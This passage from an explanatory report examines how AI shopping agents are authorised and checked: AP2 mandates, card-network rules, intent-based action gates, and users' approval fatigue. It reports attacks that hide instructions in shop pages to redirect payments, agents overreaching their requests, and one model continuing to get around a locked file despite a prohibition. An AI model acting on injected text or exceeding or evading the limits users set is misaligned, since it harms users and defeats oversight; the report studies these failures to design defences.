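Somebody would first have to define that field, because AP2's standard limits on a checkout cover only the merchant and a list of acceptable products with their quantities. The route and date in the example would also need either a new field or a list of particular flights. Anyone can define a field by giving it a unique name, a format and a rule for checking it, but a merchant must treat a limit it doesn't recognise as failed. This is a safe default, but a traveller who adds several unusual conditions may find that no airline can sell the ticket without asking them to confirm. Developers are still proposing checks beyond item and price. A draft from May 2026 on the website of the IETF, which develops internet standards, would have agents check outside conditions at the time of payment.

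The agent could instead search on Monday evening and ask the traveller to approve three particular flights. The traveller might then notice the short connection, but would have more to read, and the fares might rise before the agent bought a ticket.

#### How many fields a traveller could foresee

A traveller who has missed a connection before may think of that field, but probably not of most others. To take invented numbers, suppose 40 separate problems could each make a ticket useless, and each has a 0.5% chance of affecting any given trip. If the problems are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

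1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

If the traveller sets limits that prevent ten of them, 30 remain:

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%

Ten extra fields reduce the risk by only about four percentage points. Real problems aren't equally likely, so a form that asked about the most common ones would do better. A travel company that has handled thousands of complaints could also suggest sensible limits. But if it suggested 40 of them, many travellers would probably approve the page without reading it.

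A broad condition can cover problems that a long list of specific conditions misses. Wagman suggests that a mandate could include the condition "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The agent would then have had to ask before buying this ticket, even if nobody had thought about customs. A refundable fare would also protect the traveller against problems not listed on any form, but it usually costs more, and there may be none under $600.

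### Who turns the request into a mandate

The traveller typed a sentence, but the signed mandate consists of fields. Under AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and then fills in the fields, and the specification does not prescribe a method for this. The language model that might misread the request therefore also writes the limits meant to protect the user from its mistakes.

AP2's main safeguard is that, when the user will be absent, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user must then approve the mandate on the trusted surface. The protocol can require the screen to show "500 apples", but it can't ensure that the user reads this before approving.

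The record's usefulness depends on where the error happened. Suppose the agent correctly writes 5 in the mandate and later orders 500. AP2's item limit includes an exact quantity, so the grocer's software should reject the order. If the grocer accepts it anyway, the record shows that the grocer failed to make a required check.

If the agent writes 500 apples in the mandate and the buyer approves it without noticing, the order matches the mandate and every check passes. The buyer can then be worse off than with no mandate, because the signed record proves that somebody with the buyer's key approved 500 apples, which gives the grocer a stronger defence than an ordinary log would.

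The screen could also have shown 5 while the mandate contained 500. That would be the fault of whoever runs the trusted surface, but the buyer would need evidence of what the screen showed. In one of AP2's examples, the text for the confirmation screen and the mandate are separate items in the agent's request, so the wallet has to make sure they match.

When the buyer has approved a wrong translation of their request, the original message is the most important evidence. AP2's standard mandate fields don't include it, partly because the designers want to keep users' conversations private, so the agent's company may have the only copy. Verifiable Intent can include the user's instructions in the signed record. If the record contained both "buy 5 apples" and a quantity of 500, the mismatch would be strong evidence against the agent's company, though the grocer could still point out that the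 buyer approved the quantity.

An agent can also translate a request in a way that benefits its provider. The traveller in the example never named an airline, so the agent chose Airlines A, B and C. It may have left out a cheaper airline that pays its provider no commission. Wagman points out that a signature can't prove the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. If the traveller approves the list, the record makes the agent's choice look like the traveller's own.

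### The case for keeping the record

AP2's designers say they intend mandates to give card networks evidence for deciding who is accountable. They don't claim that a mandate itself determines who should pay. A network could compare what the user approved with what the merchant sold, instead of relying on each side's recollection.

This would help with some of the test purchases. In the apples case, the mandate would show whether the error came before or after the buyer's approval, and so whether to look first at the agent or at the grocer. A buyer who had approved the exact item and later regretted it would find it much harder to claim that they never authorised the purchase. The dishonest shop would have signed a promise to supply a camera, and that promise would support the buyer's claim that the camera never arrived. The buyer's limits would also cap the loss, even if the agent acted on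 every claim on the page.

The record helps least with the flight, because it can't settle whether the ticket had to allow time for customs. But the traveller and the agent's company would no longer need to argue about whether the traveller appointed this agent, what the price limit was or whether somebody altered the order.

Some users may prefer not to have a signed record of their instructions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* discusses who would be liable under Regulation E if an agent misread an instruction. The customer would usually be liable if they gave the agent access to the account, and a signed mandate could help the bank show that they did. But the mandate could also help the customer recover the money from the agent's company.

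Merchants can also use the record before a sale. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that Verifiable Intent gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask the user for further confirmation. A grocer could ask for confirmation of an unusually large order, even if the mandate allows the order.

### Visa's duties for agent providers

Visa's approach relies more on rules for the companies that provide agents. According to Goodwin, a company that lets users place orders through AI agents must do the following:

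- register with Visa
- verify and authenticate the user's instruction
- enforce controls that reflect what the user delegated
- keep records, including details of each transaction

The third duty could matter for the apple order. If the cardholder asked for five, a provider whose controls check only the total price probably hasn't matched those controls to the delegation. Visa's rule that agents may use only the cardholder's own criteria would be hard to apply to the flight, because the cardholder set the destination, date and price but left the agent to choose a connection.

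A provider that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but its users can still claim that it broke its contract or exceeded their instructions. Goodwin advises providers to specify how much discretion the agent has over conditions the user didn't mention. A mandate could state, for example, that the agent may choose any connection the airline sells. The traveller would then have a weaker claim over the one-hour connection, but would at least have been warned that the agent might choose it.

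### American Express's protection for agent purchases

American Express promises to pay for some of these mistakes itself. On 14 April 2026 American Express announced software tools for companies that build shopping agents, together with Amex Agent Purchase Protection. It described the protection as something it would offer "in the future". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main terms, with full conditions to follow:

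- The card must be a US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its tools.
- The agent must send American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder has authenticated.
- The purchase must involve an eligible agent error, such as a departure from that intent.
- The cardholder must first start a return with the merchant, where possible.

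The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. It would supplement the ordinary dispute process. American Express can reject fraudulent claims, and may not cover a purchase if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify. It gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. It also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

The buyer who authenticated a request for five apples and received 500 would have a good claim after trying to return them. If the agent had written 500 in the authenticated intent, the purchase would match it, and the buyer would probably have no claim. The traveller would have the same problem, because the flight matches every limit in the mandate. If the mandate had included the two-hour condition, the booking would be an eligible error, and the traveller wouldn't need to return the non-returnable ticket.

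The exclusion for subjective requests is understandable. If a cardholder asks for a "really nice" hotel, American Express has no reliable way to tell a poor choice from a change of mind. But people often use agents for help with such choices. A user who asks for the best laptop under $500 may be protected if the agent spends $550, but not if it buys a terrible laptop for $450.

American Express is better placed than Visa to make this promise because it runs its own network and also issues cards and signs up merchants. So it can see more of the transaction and decide to bear the loss without negotiating with a separate card issuer. In October the company was also developing a system to check the customer's purchase intent before an agent pays, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026).

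Apetrei reports that ChatGPT Wallet is the first service to use the American Express tools. Its users still approve every purchase, so the buyer as well as the software would have to let an order for 500 apples through.

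## Checking each action against the user's request

A mandate covers a purchase, but in the course of making it an agent may also read the user's email, fill in forms, upload a passport scan and cancel an earlier booking. The agent often has permission to do all of this because the user's other tasks require it. Some recent designs therefore check whether each action fits the task the user set, after first checking that the agent's credentials permit it.

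Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise last month's expenses. The agent can also export the company's accounts, because the finance team uses it for that every quarter. If the agent starts an export during the summary task, the first gate allows it, but the second should stop it because the summary doesn't require an export.

The second gate needs to check more than whether an action is useful. Zhou and Zhang point out that contributing to the task makes an action relevant but doesn't authorise it. In one of their examples, an agent can prepare a report on local machines or send the records to an outside analysis service. Both methods produce the report, but the user may never have agreed to share the records.

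### A certificate written from the request

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, put the second gate on a server between the agent and its tools. They distinguish three kinds of intent:

- *Expressed intent* is the request as the user typed it.
- *Inferred intent* is what the software takes the request to mean.
- *Authorised intent* is the part of that interpretation that the agent's standing permissions allow.

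What the user wanted but didn't type is not on the list. The server records its interpretation in a short-lived *certificate* and judges the agent's actions against it. For the request "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", a simplified certificate might contain:

```
Request:      hash of the user's message
Allowed:      create
Forbidden:    update, delete, export
Resource:     one record, dated yesterday
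Effect:       a draft, amount up to 23.50
Confidence:   0.86
Expires:      in five minutes
```

An agent that tried to enter 2,350 would fail the check. This is much the same error as ordering 500 apples instead of 5.

The server uses the certificate twice. Before the agent starts planning, the server hides tools the request doesn't need, so an agent asked to write a summary never sees the export tool. When the agent proposes an action, the server checks its type, records, amount and likely effect against the certificate. If they don't match, the server refuses the action or asks for clarification. Otherwise, it may carry out the action immediately, save it as a draft, preview its impact or wait for confirmation. It never immediately carries out an action that is risky or based on a low-confidence interpretation.

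Only the user's message can produce a certificate, so an instruction to export every record hidden on a web page doesn't add "export" to the allowed actions. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they approve, the server issues one certificate for the search and another for the deletion after the user has chosen a record.

A certificate can only narrow the agent's permissions:

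P_session(u) ≼ P_static(a)

Here u is the request, a is the agent's software, and ≼ means "no more permissive than". The rule holds because the server accepts an action only if it passes both the ordinary permission check and the certificate check. Software that misreads the request might hide a useful tool from the agent but can't give it a new one.

Like the rule for narrowing access tokens, this one doesn't ensure that the agent stays within the request. A certificate for 500 apples breaks no rule if the agent may place large orders. Zhu and Wang prove that actions stay within the request only by also assuming that the certificate is at least as narrow as the request and that the server doesn't underestimate what an action will do.

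#### Tests with real models

Zhu and Wang first tested the gate with certificates they wrote themselves. The tests contained 74 cases with an attack, a mismatch or an unclear request. Without certificates, the system either showed the agent an unjustified high-risk tool or accepted an unwanted action in every case, while with certificates it never did either. No language model took part, so the result mainly shows that the software enforces a correct certificate.

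They then had three models with freely downloadable weights write the certificates and choose the actions. Each model attempted 34 invented tasks three times.

| Type of task | Trials | Accepted as drafts | Completed outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous | 198 | 40 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 108 | 36 | 0 |

The gate let no unwanted action run to completion, but no ordinary task was completed outright either. A gate that never let anything finish would produce the same results. The draft acceptance rates are more informative. The system accepted 20% of drafts for unwanted actions and 33% of drafts for ordinary tasks, a small difference. The gate only partly explains the low rate for ordinary tasks, because the model called a tool incorrectly in 67 of those trials.

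Of the 40 unwanted drafts, 24 had inflated amounts and got through because the certificate's limit was missing or too weak. The other 16 came from attacks that disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. In a separate test, the models were much better at identifying the kind of action, such as a purchase or an export, than at recording its precise limits. They identified the kind correctly for 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records for only 18% to 58%.

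Zhu and Wang also applied a stricter check to the saved results. It would have rejected all 40 unwanted drafts, but would have kept only 15 of the 36 ordinary ones. They wrote the check's rules after seeing the failures, so it might do worse on new cases.

The study used no real users or data. It had no matching run of the same models without the certificates, so it can't show how much the second gate contributed. The three models are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably copy an amount more reliably.

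### An intent specification declared in advance

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has whoever starts the session declare its purpose before the agent begins. The agent can't change this declaration, called an intent specification. For the trip to Denver, it might contain:

```
Objective:    book a trip to Denver on 12 March
Resources:    airline booking sites, travel calendar
Actions:      search, read, book
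Prohibited:   work email
```

It can also tie actions to resources, for example by allowing the agent to read the calendar but book only on airline sites. The gate matches each proposed action against these entries with ordinary code, so no language model judges whether the action serves the objective. It checks the prohibitions first, and they override everything else. If work email is prohibited and somebody adds it to the permitted resources by mistake, the agent still can't access it.

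The specification also fixes what happens when an action doesn't fit:

- *Strict* refuses the action.
- *Warn* allows it and keeps a more detailed log.
- *Audit* allows it and marks it as a departure from the declared task.

Only the strict setting blocks actions. A company could start with one of the other settings to find out how often the gate would have blocked legitimate work.

#### Why the intent check is narrower than the scope check

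Let S be the agent's scope and Ψ the intent specification. R(S) and A(S) are the resources and types of action that the scope permits, and R_Ψ and A_Ψ are those that the specification permits. Muruaga's refinement result is:

if R_Ψ ⊆ R(S) and A_Ψ ⊆ A(S), then for every action a, Admit_Ψ(a) ⇒ Admit_S(a)

If the specification lists only resources and action types that the scope permits, any action that passes the intent check also passes the scope check. This is because an action passes the intent check only if its resource is in R_Ψ and its type is in A_Ψ, and the scope permits everything in both sets. The system checks that the scope covers both sets when the session begins.

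The reverse doesn't hold, because the scope may allow actions that the task doesn't need. If the scope lets the agent delete calendar entries but the Denver specification doesn't, a deletion passes the scope check and fails the intent check. The intent check is useful only because of actions like this one. If the specification copied the scope, the two checks would always agree.

The result covers resources and types of action, but only for one action at a time. Muruaga's system also bans certain combinations of actions in a session, such as reading confidential documents and then emailing outsiders. Here a declared intent can *loosen* a rule, because the ban on a pair of actions lifts if the specification explicitly authorises both. This is sensible when a user wants to send a confidential contract to a client, but it also lets whoever writes the specification expand the combinations of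 actions the agent may take.

#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In 609 pairings of a task with an attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, so the tests didn't depend on whether the model would fall for the attack. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

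| Attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding a false calendar entry | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Muruaga credits these reductions mainly to the intent check. The system also stopped every attempt to steal data, mostly through the banned combinations.

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as one the task needed. Twelve of these added calendar entries during office tasks that involved similar changes. Overall, 30% of the manipulation attacks on office tasks succeeded, compared with none on the travel tasks, where there was no such overlap. The other four were deletions that succeeded because the list of banned combinations was incomplete.

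The protection also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed. In separate runs with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when nobody was available to approve high-impact actions, and by 8.6 points with simulated approvals. Banking tasks had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals. These drops come from the whole system, so they don't show the effect of the intent check alone.

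All the tests were simulations, and the attackers didn't adapt to the gate over several steps. The design doesn't check the details of an individual action, such as the amount of a payment. Muruaga expressly excludes poor choices that fit both the scope and the declared intent.

### When the request leaves something out

Both designs compare actions with some version of the request, so any gaps in the request are also gaps in the check. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when an instruction is incomplete. It removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the restrictions in 48 computer tasks, then tested five models in each of four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in total.

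| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the instructions omitted a goal, but not when they omitted a restriction. The scoring in the last row is harsh, because the researchers judged agents against restrictions missing from their instructions. The unusable flight was a similar case, though, because the traveller never mentioned connections. A gate that checks actions against the same incomplete request is unlikely to catch the problem.

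Vague references cause a different problem, because the agent has to guess which target the user meant. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting an old copy of some code, using 2,208 different wordings in total. When the instruction named the exact target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. That fell to 8.6% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one", which could fit several targets. Across all runs, agents chose a wrong target or did too much in 27.0% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the combination of model and agent program. A second gate doesn't automatically fix this, because whoever turns "delete the old one" into a certificate also has to guess which one the user meant.

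Stating the limits of a request greatly reduces unrequested actions. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on harmless requests. It took no unrequested actions when the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. When they removed only that statement from the same scenarios, the rate of unrequested actions rose to 17.1%. Tests that spell out the limits can therefore make an agent look safer than it will be with ordinary users.

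Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, made their test more realistic by starting from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through and had another model take over as the user and steer it towards one of three situations. About 70% of the 900 resulting runs, which covered three recent models, received the lowest possible score for overreach. But the behaviour each situation was meant to reveal appeared in 1% to 94% of runs, depending mostly on the situation.

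In one situation, the agent had to edit a locked file. When the project's instructions expressly prohibited getting around the lock, two of the models stopped doing so entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued. This is a good reason to enforce prohibitions outside the model, as Muruaga does.

### How many of the gate's alarms are right

Even an accurate gate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take 10,000 permitted actions, 1% of which users did not intend. A gate that flags 90% of the unintended actions and 5% of the intended ones would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

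| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Intended | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right:

90 ÷ 585 ≈ 15%

If the gate blocks everything it flags, it stops 5.5 wanted actions for every unwanted one, and it still misses ten unwanted actions. That may be worthwhile for actions that could destroy a company's database, but not for grocery orders that the buyer can easily cancel. False alarms also become more likely over a long task. If a task takes 20 intended actions and the errors are independent, the gate has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of wrongly blocking at least one.

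Claude Code has had a gate of this kind since March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks the agent's proposed action against the user's messages to determine whether the user authorised it. An action isn't authorised just because it relates to the user's goal. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks the actions it flags.

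Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the miss rate on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The table applies both rates to the 10,000 hypothetical actions, again assuming that 1% are unintended.

| Gate | Unintended actions flagged | Intended actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
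| Anthropic's first stage alone | 93 | 842 | 10% |
| Both of Anthropic's stages | 83 | 40 | 68% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from 8.5% of harmless actions to 0.4%, but raises the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common unintended actions are. If only 0.1% of actions were unintended, about 17% of the full gate's flags would be correct.

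In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

A wrongful block does less harm if the agent can try something else. Claude Code receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer method. A person takes over only after repeated blocks. By August this was the default on several of Anthropic's paid plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A shopping agent may have fewer alternatives, because a cheap fare can sell out while it looks for another way to book.

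### The four purchases at the second gate

The table shows how the four test purchases would probably fare under the two designs, if the certificate and the specification reflect what the buyer typed. The misled agent has two rows because the shop can deceive it in different ways.

| Purchase | Zhu and Wang's certificate | Muruaga's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Misled agent, with hidden text that redirects the payment to an unrelated account | Blocked | Blocked, if it treats transfers and purchases as different actions |
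| Wrong quantity | Blocked, if the certificate includes the number five | Allowed |
| Misled agent, with a false description of a camera | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unusable flight | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change of mind | Allowed | Allowed |

The gate works best when an action is unrelated to the task. Buying a camera doesn't require a transfer to a stranger's account, and booking a flight doesn't require deleting old emails. Either design can stop such an action without specialised information about cameras or flights.

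The apple order is a harder case because the buyer did ask for apples, and only the number is wrong. Muruaga's design doesn't check the number. Zhu and Wang's does, but the models in their tests often failed to record such limits. A certificate for 500 would let the order through, just as a mistaken mandate would.

The gate allows the regretted purchase and the order for the nonexistent camera because both match the request.

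The flight is the hardest case for the gate because, as with the signed mandate, it meets every stated limit but is a poor way of doing what the traveller asked. A language model given the itinerary might flag the one-hour connection as something few travellers would want. But Anthropic keeps web pages and other tool results from its gate because they can contain hidden instructions. It also found that including them along with the agent's own messages made the gate worse at catching overreach. A gate that read the airline's page to catch the short connection would also have to read the dishonest shop's page, where the same text could mislead both the agent and the gate.

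## When to ask the user, and what an approval proves

An agent that is unsure about a one-hour connection can ask the traveller before it pays. Asking takes the traveller's attention, so it is worthwhile only if the agent is unsure enough and a mistake would be serious enough. To decide whether to ask, somebody has to estimate how likely the traveller is to want the booking. Bhatia and Neuman, computer scientists at the University of Southern California, argue that nobody can confirm such an estimate.

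### Whether anyone can confirm intent

Their argument has five steps:

1. Just before an agent acts, a system can ask whether the action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted.
2. Anyone can check the rules again afterwards. If the system predicted that a ticket would cost less than $600, the receipt shows whether it did.
3. Nobody can check in the same way what the user wanted, because other people can't observe the user's state of mind. Ratings and complaints are indirect evidence, and they depend partly on how things turned out.
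4. A match with the user's intent is therefore only an estimate, even after the event, and it is misleading to call it "verified".
5. Systems should report the two results separately, with a pass or fail for the rules and a probability for the match with intent.

For the flight, such a report might read "spending limit: pass" and "match with your request: about 70%". Bhatia and Neuman argue that even if nobody can check the second number, it at least shows the user the uncertainty that the word "verified" hides. That's fair, but an exact-looking 70% can mislead if nobody knows how often such numbers are right.

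The third step depends on what intent means. It is strongest if intent is the traveller's actual state of mind. If intent means a reasonable reading of the request, it is wrong to claim that there is nothing to check against. The request and the itinerary are on record, and a few sensible people could read them and decide whether a competent agent would have booked this flight. They might disagree about whether an hour is enough, so their answer would be less certain than a receipt, and there is still a case for reporting the two results separately.

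Courts also have to infer intent, and in an ordinary civil case the judge asks only what the evidence makes more likely than not. Bhatia and Neuman could accept this, since such a finding is itself an estimate. But a court can spend days on one contract and hear both sides, while an agent may have a second to decide, and nobody reviews most of its decisions. The agent's one advantage over the court is that it can ask the user before any harm occurs.

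### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that an action matches what the user wants, *L* the loss that nobody can recover if it doesn't, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If the user's answers are reliable, a question prevents that loss, so the agent should ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 0.95 and an interruption costs the user $2 worth of time and irritation.

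| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket | $540 | $27 | Ask |
| Small purchase | $20 | $1 | Go ahead |

With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever more than $40 is at stake.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the *value of information*. In Dong, Hu and colleagues' *Value of Information* (2026), the agent considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its choice, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight test, the researchers could score each choice against preferences recorded in the data, an advantage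 that real agents lack.

How much a question disrupts work also varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who oversees several agents. Each question can delay the answer to another, so an agent can't decide whether to ask based only on its own uncertainty. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer.

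The agent can also search for the answer before asking the user. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the traveller's old emails mention a minimum connection time, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it is there. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask.

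### Why the size of the loss matters most

An agent is well calibrated if, when it gives actions a 95% chance of being right, about 95% of them are. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of tasks.

Training can help an agent judge its chances of success when a task has a clear result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained on whether they eventually completed simulated tasks. Their calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. No such result shows whether an agent did what the user intended. If a traveller sprints through the airport, catches the second flight and never complains, the company's records may count the booking as a success. Bhatia and Neuman note that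 such feedback measures what users tolerate.

A company could instead pay people to judge a sample of bookings, using only what the agent knew at the time. Their judgements would calibrate the agent against a reasonable reading of requests, though not against the wishes of an unusual traveller. Even without this calibration, an agent's stated confidence can help rank its decisions, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). The agent could then ask about the purchases it is least sure of, even if nobody knows how likely each is to be wrong.

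The agent can usually find out much more easily how much of the loss is recoverable, by checking whether the fare conditions allow refunds. When the loss is large, the agent doesn't need an exact value for p. With $540 at stake and a $2 interruption, it should ask unless p is above 99.6%, and few agents could justify that much confidence. With $20 at stake, the threshold is 90%, so a modest error in p could change the decision.

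Bhatia and Neuman would therefore make reversibility the main factor in how sure an agent must be before it acts. The agent might still ask few questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified about a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask about once in every 125 actions. But a model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were software work. Shopping agents probably take irreversible actions more often.

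The price of a purchase can also be a poor guide to the loss if the purchase is a mistake. Returning an unwanted coat takes some postage and a trip to the post office, but a traveller who misses a wedding loses more than $540.

#### When stopping is the expensive choice

Refusing to act can also cause an irreversible loss. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an agent to secure a rental flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID, which the user never agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and the flat.

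A person could have negotiated with the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to offer the user that choice before it gives up. It would summarise what the agent has completed, what it can undo, what is still pending and what is irreversible. They would also have the system attach a remedy to each permission it issues. A permission to reserve money would include an instruction to release it if the task fails, although such an instruction cannot recover a forfeited deposit.

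Asking at that point is also risky, because a dishonest agency could take a deposit to pressure the user into handing over the documents later. The agent would do better to find out which documents the agency requires before paying anything. If it has already paid, it can withhold the data until the user answers, but this works only if the user replies before the application expires.

### When people approve without reading

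The rule so far assumes that the user reads the question. Let *b* be the share of approvals that users give without reading. The benefit of asking falls to:

(1 − b) × (1 − p) × L

For the $540 ticket, the benefit of asking is $2.70 if b is 0.9 and $1.35 if b is 0.95. Once users approve more than about 93% of prompts unread, a $2 interruption costs more than it saves. Buying without asking still has an expected loss of $27, so the agent needs some other protection, such as a refundable fare, or it should not buy the ticket.

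*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no information value if the answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor its authorisation, nor the value of its later actions. When a user approves a prompt without reading it, the agent learns nothing about what the user wants, but the approval may change the agent's authorisation and therefore who pays for a mistake. The agent's company may therefore gain from a prompt that does nothing for the user, which gives it a reason to ask too often.

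#### Evidence from agent approvals

Anthropic tested how well people review the actions of its coding agent. It had 1,053 paid testers work in an artificial environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company published these results to support making the gate the default. The testers' own work was not at risk, so people may be more careful in their jobs.

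If shoppers missed bad bookings at the same rates, asking about the ticket would be worth about $4.60 early in a session and $1.35 after 50 prompts. Each extra prompt therefore makes later prompts less useful, and the $2 doesn't include that cost.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The group that had to approve or deny every action approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of those that went beyond the task.

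| Action beyond the task | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a participant could have wanted the insurance even though the task didn't require it.

Another group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task.

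People describe their own behaviour more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, although 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, suggests that users often don't notice when their attention lapses. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline.

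A similar change appears in real projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

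Experienced users may approve fewer actions but still supervise the agent. Anthropic found that they let its coding agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but also interrupted it more often. Interrupting works for a long coding task, where a user can see a mistake developing, but it is much less useful for a purchase, which is over in an instant.

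Asking users at better-chosen points may help. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where in a long task a check would save the most time. In a simulation with 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The method assumes that users can tell correct results from incorrect ones. In an earlier trial, when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, some participants couldn't tell whether the choice was right.

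### What an approval proves

As with a quick complaint, an approval's value as evidence depends on a ratio: how often people approve actions they want, divided by how often they approve actions they don't want.

In Yan's first group, the ratio is 94 ÷ 40, or about 2.3, if "wanted" means that the task required the action. An approval is therefore only weak evidence that the user wanted the action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of all prompts, and its testers approved about 86% of the dangerous ones. These figures come from different people in different settings, but together they give a ratio of only 1.1.

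The ratio falls to 1 if the screen leaves out the decisive fact. A traveller who sees only the price and the airline will approve a one-hour connection as readily as a three-hour one. (Agency law reaches a similar result by requiring a principal to know the material facts before ratifying a purchase.)

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same problem in software. A prompt may ask a user to approve a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the user is also approving whatever the script contains.

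A screen can also show a fact without its consequence. "Connection: 1 h 00 min" is accurate, but many travellers won't realise that they have to clear customs in that time. A better question would be: "This ticket leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck your bags, and you can't get a refund. Buy it?" Approving that would be strong evidence that the traveller accepted the risk. But an agent can write this question only if it has noticed the problem. If it hasn't, the size of the possible loss may still lead it to ask, but probably about the price.

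People may also engage more with a choice they understand. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans contain more to disagree with.

### Undoing a purchase instead of asking

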